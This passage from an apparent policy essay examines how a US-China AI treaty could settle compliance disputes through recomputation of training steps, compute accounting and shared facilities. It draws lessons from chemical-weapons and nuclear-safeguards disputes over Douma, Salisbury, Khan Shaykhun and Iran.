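The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out a full dispute process. It would ban most training runs above 10^24 operations. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body would receive the code and supervised access to the data, and could request checkpoints. This body would have much of what it needs to serve as the second party in a dispute game, though the draft does not describe one.

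The process borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention but moves faster. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to respond, compared with ten days to respond under the Convention. A dispute game could easily fit within these deadlines, because the largest run normally allowed is a hundredth the size of the 10^26-operation example in the previous section. Reruns that took about five days in that example would take little more than an hour on the same machines.

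An accuser that isn't satisfied with the response can go to an Executive Council, which can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

The Council's first two members would be the United States and China. It makes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body. Neither the article on the Council nor the one on disputes requires an accused member to step aside, so a finding against either country would seem to need that country's own vote. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board found Iran in breach by a majority vote. The consensus rule and the veto might persuade each rival to join,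 but they also let each block a ruling against itself.

Protective Actions allow a state to act even when the Council is blocked. A state with "credible evidence" that another is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It should try measures such as sanctions first unless the matter is urgent, but it doesn't have to wait for the Council to find a violation. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the attacker could presumably veto any criticism. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will encourage states to wait for a ruling, but they accept that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary. The referee's calculation might then be used mostly to justify an attack publicly.

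A losing state could also withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving. A government that had just rejected a ruling seems unlikely to dismantle its data centres to comply with the same treaty. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but leave it out of the draft.

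### Where the four views part

The views differ on three questions. The first is whether a government loses its grounds for rejecting a finding once anyone can redo the calculation, and the hopeful view depends on the answer being yes. The second is whether a state that helped to design and run the referee would still abide by its rulings after an important one went against it. The third is what a rejected finding can still achieve through other states, and whether that is enough when the loser is as powerful as the United States or China.

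## Whether a repeatable check removes the grounds for rejection

Russia, Syria and Iran raised eight main objections to the findings against them. The table shows whether a government could still raise each one against a referee that repeats the disputed operation exactly. No states have been through such a dispute, so the answers are inferences from how the dispute game works.

| Objection | Where it arose | Effect of exact recomputation | Reason |
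|---|---|---|---|
| Staged scene | Douma | Moves it to the inputs | Nobody can stage a multiplication, but a state could commit to the records of a decoy run. |
| Broken custody of samples | Douma | Removes it for committed data | A fingerprint exposes any later change, whoever held the data in the meantime. |
| Omitted expert opinion | Douma | Removes it for the arithmetic | The product of two matrices does not depend on anyone's judgment, although explaining an error might. |
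| Hostile intelligence source | Iran | Moves it to completeness | Checking a declared step takes no intelligence, but suspicion of a hidden data centre will often start with some. |
| Reopened file | Iran | Leaves it untouched | An old checkpoint gives the same answer years later, but only the agreement can say whether anyone may still ask. |
| Sabotage | Iran | Moves it to the inputs | The calculation shows that a number is wrong, but not whether the state or a foreign hacker made it wrong. |
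| Unlawful mandate | Douma | Leaves it untouched | A government that denies the referee's right to rule has no need to dispute the arithmetic. |
| Biased voters | Both | Leaves it untouched | States still have to vote on whether the wrong number is a breach. |

Recomputation works best against complaints about custody and expert judgment, and Russia and Syria put much of their effort over Douma into such complaints. But to reject a finding, a government needs only one objection that it can defend in public, and recomputation doesn't answer objections about law and politics. For example, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna complained that the states behind a November 2024 Board resolution had themselves broken the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States had left that deal in 2018, and no measurement of uranium could have answered the complaint.

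### Whether the record belongs to the run

A fingerprint does not show that the chips in the declared data centre produced the file. A state could train a permitted model on part of its hardware, commit to that run, and train a forbidden model on the rest. The referee would replay steps from the permitted run, find every number correct, and clear the state despite the forbidden run.

Random replays force a state to train a decoy for nearly all of its steps. Each replay starts from a committed checkpoint and has to arrive at the next one exactly, so the state can't make the checkpoints up. A decoy that claims 10^26 operations will therefore use about that many. Inspectors could then compare the declared total with what the chips could have done in the time, a method called compute accounting. Baker and colleagues would estimate the expected total from sensors such as power meters. They also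 warn that a state might design code and data to fool partial replays, and they list testing for this as an unsolved problem.

The accounting would have to be precise. If a data centre could do 10^26 operations and its declared work explained 99% of them, the remaining 1% would be 10^24 operations, the 2025 draft treaty's ceiling for most training runs.

An accused state could also defend itself by casting doubt on the inputs. Iran blamed saboteurs for the uranium particles, and a government that lost a ruling could say that a hacker had altered its weights before anyone fingerprinted them, or had stolen the key it uses to sign its commitments. Intelligence services break into computer networks, so outsiders couldn't dismiss such a claim without investigating it. An agreement could make the excuse harder to use by requiring a fingerprint of each checkpoint soon after the state saves it, and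 by setting a short deadline for reporting break-ins. A claim of sabotage first made after the ruling would then look weak, as Iran's did when it came three years after inspectors had sampled Turquzabad.

### What a declaration leaves out

Even if the record is genuine and every step in it is right, the rival may be more worried about a run that the state never declared. A declaration's completeness is much harder to establish than its correctness.

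In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Even with that access, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in only 75 of the 137. For 61 others, it drew that conclusion only about the material they had declared, which does not mean it suspected them. In 2026 the European Union still counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and noted that the agency was still evaluating 63 more.

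The narrower assurance also depends on access. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that it could not rule out diversion even of declared material unless Iran reported on the affected facilities and let inspectors check them. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

Syria's case shows how misleading a correct declaration can be. Assad's government declared 26 sites and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but the United Nations says more than 100 other sites may have been involved. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that inspectors had raised 26 issues about Syria's declarations since 2014, and that 19 remained open that March. In May inspectors reported dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

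Those weapons came to light only after the government had fallen. Its successor let inspectors visit suspected sites, gave them more than 50,000 pages of documents, and allowed them to interview experts from the old programme. Even with this access, when inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, they learned that somebody had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. No amount of work on the declared stockpile would have revealed any of this.

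An AI referee would be in the same position, since it could recompute only what a state has declared. Baker and colleagues divide undeclared computing into secret work at known data centres and work at data centres that nobody else knows about.

With the traffic records proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the operator of a known site would later have to show that its declared work accounts for everything that passed in and out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies secure devices for monitoring AI chips, argues that near-complete records of a site's work would support the limited claim that no significant forbidden work took place there. The claim would not cover other sites.

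To find hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, partly because many small data centres can train one model together. Ansari writes that infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone doesn't show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such methods raise false alarms. Chips that count their own operations would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to become common enough. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train large models on the seabed and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal the site. It starts from the premise that nobody knows whether underwater sites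 can be built on the necessary scale.

The search for hidden computing would also depend on the kinds of evidence that a repeatable check was supposed to replace. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They concede that intelligence is harder for third parties to verify. If the United States relied on an informant to accuse China of running a secret data centre, the referee would have nothing to recompute until someone got inside, and China could answer, as Iran did, that a hostile government had supplied the evidence.

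### The referee's own machines

The final operation is a small enough calculation that each state, and any neutral country with the inputs, could repeat it on its own machine, even one built years before the dispute. If all of these machines gave the same number, that would answer a losing state's claim that someone had rigged the referee's computer. The state could then dispute only the agreed software and rounding rules, which its experts could have read before it signed.

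The larger computer that replays sampled steps is harder to trust because it needs AI chips and handles the trainer's secret weights. The trainer would worry about a hidden channel that leaks the weights, and its rival would worry about a hidden fault that makes false steps look correct. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for AI chips and list checking that a chip matches its published design as an open problem.

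The accuser has more reason than the accused to fear a rigged replay. The dispute game would expose a false alarm once the referee repeated the single operation, but the game would never begin if the replay missed a violation.

### The BZ control sample

Chemical analysis by several laboratories is about as close as the OPCW comes to a repeatable check, and Russia has contested that too. On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. At Britain's request, an OPCW team collected its own samples and sent them to four designated laboratories, whose skills the organisation tests regularly. On 12 April the OPCW reported that the laboratories' results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical,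 without stating where it came from.

Two days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, announced that Moscow had confidential findings from one of the laboratories, at Spiez in Switzerland. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he said that the samples contained BZ and its precursor, and that NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals while the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. BZ incapacitates people but does not normally kill them. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* notes that Moscow did have its own variant of BZ. It adds that Lavrov confirmed in the same speech that the laboratory had found A-234, a Novichok. The document he was quoting therefore supported the OPCW's identification.

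Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, replied at an Executive Council meeting on 18 April. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), the chemical was 3Q, a precursor of BZ, and came from a control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had prepared this sample, whose contents it knew, to check the other laboratories' work. Two laboratories correctly reported the 3Q. Üzümcü said it had "nothing to do with the samples collected" in Salisbury.

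Russia rejected the explanation. In Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent*, Viktor Kholstov, who headed a Russian government centre on the weapons conventions, asked why the OPCW had needed to add such a chemical when the laboratories were already certified. A certified laboratory can still make a mistake on a particular day, and a control shows whether it did. Kholstov also said OPCW officials had confirmed that the samples contained BZ itself. In his published remarks, Üzümcü mentioned only the precursor, and only in the control.

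Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called on the OPCW to end "this cat-and-mouse game" and release "all available data", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018). Her complaint about the data was fair. Member states received the OPCW's report, but the organisation does not show them the laboratories' full reports, because it wants to protect the laboratories' identities. Spiez, a laboratory Lavrov had already named, said that its contract prevented it from confirming or denying anything. Other governments therefore could not check what Lavrov said about the findings, even though the findings had already reached Moscow.

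Even so, releasing the data might not have changed Russia's position. Shulgin (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, told the Council that Russia would accept no conclusion about the case until its experts had access to the analysis, the victims and all the information Britain held. Only the analysis concerned the chemistry. He also said that Britain had invented the procedure and that the Convention contained nothing like it. According to the OPCW, however, Russia asked for a technical assistance visit of its own in July 2025.

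The United Nations (2018) circulated a critique questioning how a chemical said to be "highly unstable in a humid environment" could be present in the sample in high concentration almost three weeks after the poisoning. Russia sent the OPCW another note about Salisbury in February 2026, nearly eight years later.

The Salisbury case gives some support to the view that a repeatable check removes the grounds for rejection, because Lavrov did not deny that the laboratory had found A-234 and Shulgin offered no rival measurement. The laboratory's precise work narrowed what Russia was willing to dispute. But Russia kept the argument going by challenging the control sample, the condition of the poison, the unreleased data and the procedure.

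An AI referee would also want to test its machines with controls, which are operations whose answers it already knows, and a leaked log of these could look like evidence of error. It could avoid the quarrel about controls by publishing a fingerprint of its list of them before each test and revealing the list afterwards. This would prove that it had not invented the controls later to explain the log.

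### Secret weights and public checking

The data problem would be worse in AI. An outsider needs the model's weights and training data to repeat a training step, and governments will not publish them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that a single outside party cannot publicly verify the result of a refereed dispute. A third country deciding whether to support sanctions might therefore have to trust the referee, much as most governments had to trust Üzümcü.

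The problem is smaller for the final operation than for the run as a whole. At two bytes per number, each of the two matrices in the worked example is about 34 megabytes. If one holds weights from a trillion-weight model, it contains less than 0.002% of the model. The referee could publish both matrices, along with the short proofs that tie them and the false output to the fingerprint the losing state had signed. Anyone with a laptop could then confirm that the state had committed to a wrong product. An agreement would have to require publication in advance, because a state that had just lost would object that even a small extract might reveal its methods or data.

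Publication would help much less when the accused state is innocent. One operation is enough to show that a run contains a false result, but showing that it contains none would require the whole run. An innocent state would have to ask third countries to trust the referee, or let more people see its secrets.

### Proofs without disclosure and shared facilities

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle solve this, but they still take a lot of computation to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives figures for low-rank fine-tuning, a low-compute kind of training that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a single step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving the 100-day run in the worked example would occupy its data centre for 100,000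 days, or more than 270 years.

However, a dispute would not need a proof of the whole run. Proving the final operation in the example would be a small job for one AI chip, even if it took a thousand times as much computation as the operation itself. That proof could show publicly that the committed output was wrong, without revealing either matrix.

The provers measured in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* first convert a model to whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, whereas developers train large models in floating-point formats. A proof about the converted numbers would not reproduce the disputed result bit for bit, so the losing state could fairly object that the proof concerned a different calculation. Building floating-point rounding into the proof would avoid this but take more computation.

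In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it computationally impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so the developer instead proves how well the finished model predicts test passages. The developer commits to a checkpoint before an auditor chooses the passages, so it can't tune the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the proof that the team measured took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check.

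This is closer to a rival's concern about what the model can do. But it would not settle a dispute over step 600,000, because a model trained in breach of an agreement could earn the same score. Liang and colleagues also use a whole-number copy of the weights, so the objection about different calculations would also apply to their method.

The alternative is to replay the disputed steps in a jointly inspected facility, where experts from both rivals could examine the hardware, watch the replay and take away only the result. If undecided countries also sent experts, more governments would have a witness they trusted. Countries that sent no one would still have to rely on the accounts of those who attended.

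Such a facility could use the secure modes that some AI chips already have to run only code that both sides approve. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and they expect most verification methods to need years of research. Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the tools a treaty would need. A shared facility will probably be possible sooner, because it mainly requires two governments to agree on guards, hardware and access, while proofs of whole training runs would have to take far less computation than they do now.

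### What would settle the question

The evidence so far suggests that exact recomputation would remove a state's grounds for disputing the arithmetic but leave it enough other grounds to reject the ruling. This evidence comes from a handful of cases, none of them about AI.

A more direct test would be a trial in which American and Chinese laboratories train the same harmless model while a neutral organiser secretly alters some steps on each side. The organiser would record whether the team the check went against accepted the arithmetic and, if not, what it disputed. With so little at stake, concessions would be weak evidence of how a government would treat a model it considered vital. But if teams denied a multiplication they could repeat on their own machines, that would be strong evidence against the view that a repeatable check removes the grounds for rejection.

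Researchers could compare higher-stakes historical disputes in which the accused state had the same data as the inspectors with those in which it did not. Iran knew the figures used to calculate its missing uranium, and it still withdrew the corrected accounts. Russia had one laboratory's findings on Salisbury but said it lacked the data it needed to judge them. A larger set of cases would show whether states with full data concede more often or just raise different objections. Researchers should also record how undecided governments voted and whether those governments had been able to repeat the measurement themselves.

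## Whether prior consent and control of the body decide acceptance

Russia says it refuses to recognise the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) because member states created the team unlawfully. If that were the main obstacle, Russia should have found it easier to accept findings from the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which it had voted for and which attributed chemical attacks in Syria before the IIT existed. The JIM is the closest available test of whether prior consent leads to acceptance.

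### Russia and the Joint Investigative Mechanism

The Security Council created the JIM on 7 August 2015 by resolution 2235. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), its job was to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", anyone who had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and the United States had proposed it together, and the vote was unanimous. Russia could have vetoed the JIM's creation and, because the mandate lasted a year at a time, could also veto each renewal. This gave Russia almost as much control as a state can have over an investigation without running it.

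In August and October 2016 the JIM reported that Syrian forces had carried out three chemical attacks in 2014 and 2015. Russia still joined a unanimous vote to renew its mandate that November, although the negotiations took weeks and the JIM lost about six months of work. The following February, Russia and China vetoed sanctions against Syria over chemical attacks. At this stage Russia recognised the JIM's authority but refused to act on its findings.

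On 4 April 2017 sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-west Syria. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) reported on 26 October that the Syrian government was responsible. Its head, Edmond Mulet, explained the evidence at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017). Several forensic institutes had judged that a bomb falling at high speed most likely made the crater from which the sarin spread. According to several sources, including Syria itself, Syrian aircraft were close to the town at the time.

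Laboratories had also compared the sarin with DF, a chemical needed to make it, which the OPCW had collected from Syria's declared stockpile in 2014, and found the same unusual marker chemicals in both. The markers also appeared in samples from Khan Shaykhun that the Syrian government had supplied, so tampering by rebels or rescuers could not easily explain the match.

Mulet admitted that the investigation had gaps. The JIM could not establish what type of aircraft dropped the bomb, or whether it took off from Syria's Shayrat airbase. Investigators never visited the town, because a jihadist group controlled it and UN security staff warned of shelling and air strikes. They did visit the airbase, but took no samples there. Mulet said that a single munition would have left little trace on a site of 10 square kilometres.

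Vladimir Safronkov, Russia's deputy ambassador, criticized the report for the lack of a site visit and the custody of the samples. He said Russian experts had calculated that a Su-22 aircraft on the track shown in the report could not have bombed the town. He argued that the crater had the wrong shape, and that nobody had found the bomb's tail or the part that mixes the sarin's ingredients. He also noted that 57 of 247 patients had reached hospital before the reported time of the attack.

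Some of this criticism was fair. Mulet told the Council that his team had examined the irregularities and that none changed its assessment, but the 57 early hospital admissions called for a fuller explanation. The flight-path argument is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes a particular aircraft on a particular track and the JIM had not identified the aircraft. It also has no bearing on the chemical match. Safronkov suggested that somebody could have copied Syria's recipe to frame it, but Mulet said this would be very difficult even for someone who knew the exact composition.

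The same report blamed Islamic State for mustard gas shells that injured two women at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. The JIM used the same methods there and did not visit that site either, yet Safronkov raised no specific objection to the finding. The evidence at Umm Hawsh was simpler, and the cases differed in other ways, but if the lack of a site visit discredited one finding, it should have cast some doubt on the other. Safronkov also said Russia had expected the JIM to deal with cases such as chemical terrorism. Russia may have consented to the JIM partly because it expected investigators to blame someone else.

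### Three vetoes

Russia had already vetoed one renewal on 24 October, two days before the report appeared. According to the United Nations, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, had first asked the Council to postpone the vote until 7 November. Russia wanted members to discuss the report before they decided. Governments can reasonably check an investigator's work before they extend its mandate, but waiting for the report also made the JIM's renewal depend on its conclusion about Syria.

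On 16 November the Council again failed to renew the JIM. Eleven of its 15 members voted for renewal, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Egypt abstained, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *8105th meeting* (2017). Nebenzia said the American draft would entrench the JIM's flaws and that Washington had made only cosmetic changes to the text. He compared the accusations against Syria to the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. A day later Russia vetoed a 30-day extension that 12 members supported, according to the United Nations (2017), and the mandate expired that night.

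Russia had offered its own draft, which would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and the airbase. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, objected that it would let Russia or any other member micromanage the JIM. Her British colleague said Russian negotiators had made clear they would not accept any investigation that blamed Syria, but this is an opponent's account of private talks. Other governments shared some of Russia's concerns. Egypt wanted field visits, China asked for better working methods, and Ethiopia, which voted for renewal, doubted that the JIM had been ready to reach its conclusion.

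Even so, the JIM counts heavily against the idea that consent is enough. Russia helped to create the body, renewed it after findings against its ally Syria, and then closed it after a more damaging finding, though its control over the body had not changed. The earlier reports had not undermined the claim that Syria had given up its declared weapons under a deal Russia had helped to arrange. The later finding, of a sarin attack using DF from the original stockpile, implied that Syria had kept some back.

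Consent did affect the investigation. Mulet reported that Syria gave the JIM "full cooperation", including its own technical studies and access to witnesses. He visited Damascus, and his experts went to Shayrat to check the logbooks. The IIT never got visas. Syria also had a duty to help the JIM under resolution 2235, so consent may not explain all the difference. But Syria's help had provided evidence against Syria, which might have made Damascus less willing to help the IIT.

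### The vote that created the IIT

After the JIM ended, 11 countries asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties. Britain proposed a draft decision supported by 30 other countries. The Conference rejected five amendments and adopted the decision on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to the research institute SIPRI. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among the 24 that voted against.

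Abstentions do not count towards the Conference's two-thirds majority, so the decision needed 71 of 106 votes and passed easily with 82. If the 26 abstentions had counted, it would have needed 88 votes and failed by six. This rule let a minority of the OPCW's 193 members give its staff a power that other members thought the Convention did not contain.

Paragraph 10 of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) told the Technical Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, but the decision gave it no general power to do so elsewhere. A state attacked on its own territory can ask the OPCW for experts to help identify the attacker. In December 2025 the OPCW (2025) told member states that a universal power to attribute attacks had been "out of the question" at the 2018 Conference. Many governments were evidently more willing to give investigators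 the power to name perpetrators in Syria than to accept the same power over themselves.

In October 2025, ten months after the fall of the Assad government it had been protecting, Russia was still telling the OPCW's Executive Council that attribution went beyond the Convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). Russia may hold this view sincerely, or it may worry about precedents for itself. But its record with the JIM makes it hard to believe that a lawful vote would have led it to accept the IIT's findings on Douma.

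### Whether the Convention allows attribution

In Kalamanov (2018), *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, Russia argued that no OPCW organ had a mandate to assign blame and that only an amendment under Article XV could create one. It said attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive power to take coercive measures against states. It also said the Conference had no right to evaluate the JIM's reports, because the JIM had not reported to the OPCW. In Al-Sabbagh (2018), *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*, Syria's ambassador likewise told the session that the decision had no legal basis in the Convention.

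Orakhelashvili, a law lecturer based in Britain, reaches much the same conclusion for different reasons in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020). He points out that winning a vote does not make a decision lawful if the organisation lacks the power to take it. In his reading, the Convention's inspections check whether a state's declarations about its weapons are true, while attribution concerns what a state did in a conflict. He also argues that the decision reverses the Convention's chain of responsibility, because the Secretariat is supposed to pass unresolved doubts up to the Executive Council, but the Conference handed this question down to the Secretariat.

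Orakhelashvili accepts only part of Russia's argument. He concedes that finding out who is liable is not enforcement, so the Security Council has no inherent monopoly on it. But he objects on practical grounds that the Secretariat has no power comparable to Resolution 2235, which bound Syria to give the JIM access to places, people and documents, and he doubted that the Secretariat could investigate a country it could not enter. The IIT's later work on Douma showed that the Secretariat could, though with weaker evidence.

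The decision's supporters relied on broad language in Article VIII. The Conference may decide "any questions, matters or issues" related to the Convention and must review compliance. The Secretariat must carry out functions the Conference delegates to it. The decision also cites a paragraph of the Convention's Verification Annex that requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any findings that might identify the weapons' origin.

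These texts answer much of Orakhelashvili's case. Under the annex, the Convention's inspections can concern use as well as possession, and Article VIII allows delegation. The Convention also bans the use of chemical weapons, and the Conference could hardly review compliance with that ban if it could never ask who had broken it. This helps answer the objection that the Conference cannot delegate a power it never had. The decision therefore looks defensible, at least as long as the team reports facts and leaves penalties to others.

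Russia was right, however, that the decision's supporters wanted a way around a veto. Albania, Germany, Sweden and others said openly that the OPCW should fill the gap left by the JIM. Russia had joined the Convention on the understanding that it had a veto in the Security Council, and even a lawful decision can upset the bargain that persuaded a powerful state to join.

### Dispute clauses that settled nothing

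Both the safeguards system and the Chemical Weapons Convention have procedures for disagreements of this kind. Article 22 of Iran's safeguards agreement, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974), provides for arbitration. Iran and the agency each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If either side fails to appoint its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to appoint one. Two of the three arbitrators must agree, and their decision is binding.

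But Article 22 excludes the most important disputes from arbitration. Iran cannot use arbitration to contest a finding by the Board of Governors that the agency is unable to rule out diversion, or any action the Board takes on such a finding. Article 18 also lets the Board demand urgent steps while arbitration over another matter continues. Iran has the right to put its case to the Board, which is also the body that made the finding.

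Arbitrators could still decide narrower questions, such as whether Iran was entitled to suspend the rule on early design information known as modified Code 3.1, but no such case is on record. Each side had reasons to avoid one, since Iran might have lost a binding ruling and the agency already had a majority on the Board. Dipublico's *Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited* argues that only the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal could settle Iran's compliance authoritatively. In practice, though, the Board's main findings are final under the agreement Iran signed. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Tehran rejected the legal basis for the report, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), but had no tribunal where it could challenge it.

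The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a court even easier to avoid. Under its *Article XIV*, states that disagree must consult each other, and can go to the ICJ only "by mutual consent". The Conference or the Executive Council can ask the court for an advisory opinion, but the UN General Assembly has to authorise the request. Such an opinion could have clarified whether the IIT was lawful, but nobody obtained one. Russia would have had to win support in the Conference that had just outvoted it, and the IIT's supporters had little reason to risk losing.

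At least one AI proposal has copied this weakness. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, says in its notes that the clause on settling disputes follows Article XIV. The draft treaty's executive council may offer its good offices, call on the parties to start talks and suggest a deadline, but none of that would force a state that had lost a ruling to appear before an independent tribunal.

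The Convention's most powerful tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, and the Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state may protect some secrets but cannot refuse the inspection outright. No member has ever requested one. The OPCW (2025) noted in July that member states have repeatedly asked its staff to be ready for one.

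*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. One of their three targets was the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited it in November 2017 and reported no activity that broke the Convention. That visit could not rule out violations there, but a challenge inspection would have allowed a further check.

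Accusers probably avoid these inspections because one that finds nothing helps the accused, a request can expose the intelligence behind it, and the accused state can demand a visit in return. An AI agreement would create the same problem. A government confident of its own intelligence might prefer to impose sanctions at once rather than give its rival a chance to win before a referee.

### When accusers override the inspectors

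José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. Member states reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. In early 2002 the United States set out to remove him, accusing him of mismanaging money, demoralising staff and pursuing ill-considered initiatives. Bustani believed the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the American case for war.

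After failing to remove OPCW Director-General José Bustani through the Executive Council, the United States called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties. On 22 April 2002 the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran were among the seven, and they lost again in 2018, when a special session voted on the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT).

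Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which later heard Brendan Whelan's case. In July 2003 it ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful. The judges held that the head of an international organisation can't be independent if member states may end a fixed term whenever they choose, and that Bustani had received no fair procedure. They awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in moral damages. His successor had already been in office for a year, so the ruling compensated Bustani without restoring the independence of the post. The tribunal did not decide whether his suspicion about Iraq was correct.

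In November 2002 the United States joined a unanimous Security Council vote that sent nuclear inspectors back to Iraq with stronger powers. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Council that after three months of intrusive inspections the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

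Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, said on television nine days later that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. American investigators who later searched the country found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. The American case for war also included chemical and biological weapons, on which other UN inspectors still had open questions. But on the nuclear charge, the United States rejected the inspectors' finding even though it had helped to send them and had every opportunity to give them its intelligence.

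Governments also change their minds about inspectors depending on what the inspectors find. In 2017 Safronkov praised ElBaradei and Hans Blix, who led the other UN inspectors in Iraq, for relying on verifiable facts, and contrasted them with the JIM. In 2020 Russia invited Bustani to speak to the Security Council about Douma, and Western members blocked him.

### An agreement between two possible losers

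Syria had no prospect of using the IIT against the United States. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China could each expect to be the accuser in some disputes and the accused in others. Each therefore has a reason to want fair rules while neither knows which side will need them, but also a reason to keep a way to escape them.

The most dangerous way out for a losing state would be a mandate that needs renewal. Each renewal would give the loser of a recent case a chance to block it, as Russia did in November 2017. Negotiators could instead keep the mandate in force until both states agree to end it. A losing state could still withdraw, refuse to pay its share or stop handing over checkpoints, but it would then be openly breaking or leaving the agreement rather than letting the mandate expire.

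Bustani's dismissal points to a second weakness. If either state could remove the referee's director, the director would have to consider how both governments might react before publishing a result. Requiring both states to agree to a removal would prevent either from punishing an unwelcome ruling alone. A separate tribunal could deal with genuine misconduct, provided it ruled before any dismissal took effect.

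Iran's safeguards agreement offers a workable compromise on the choice of inspectors. Under Article 9, Iran can object to any inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the IAEA's Board of Governors decides what to do. Two rival states could have the same right to reject individual experts, but they have no equivalent of the Board, and neither would trust the other to judge whether its refusals were reasonable. They would need to agree on an outside authority in advance, perhaps with a standing list of experts both had already approved.

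The two states could also use Article 22 without its exclusion. The referee would decide whether the disputed operation was correct, and three arbitrators would decide whether an error breached the agreement. While the arbitrators considered the case, both states could preserve the relevant records and pause the disputed run, much as the Board can demand urgent action from Iran during arbitration. But the third arbitrator would often have the deciding vote, and the United States and China might prefer a deadlock to giving someone from a third country the power to rule against them on their most valuable technology.

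None of these rules would hold an accuser to a ruling that clears its rival. The accuser could say that the real violation is in an undeclared data centre. American officials made a similar argument about Iraq, treating the inspectors' failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. An agreement could require the accuser to name the suspected site and wait for an inspection before imposing any penalty. But the Convention already has a strong inspection right of that kind, and no accuser has ever used it.

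Joint control would still be worth having because it might secure evidence. A dispute game depends on the accused state's records and reruns, and Syria's cooperation with the JIM suggests that a state is more likely to provide them to a referee it helped design.

### Cases that would test the claim further

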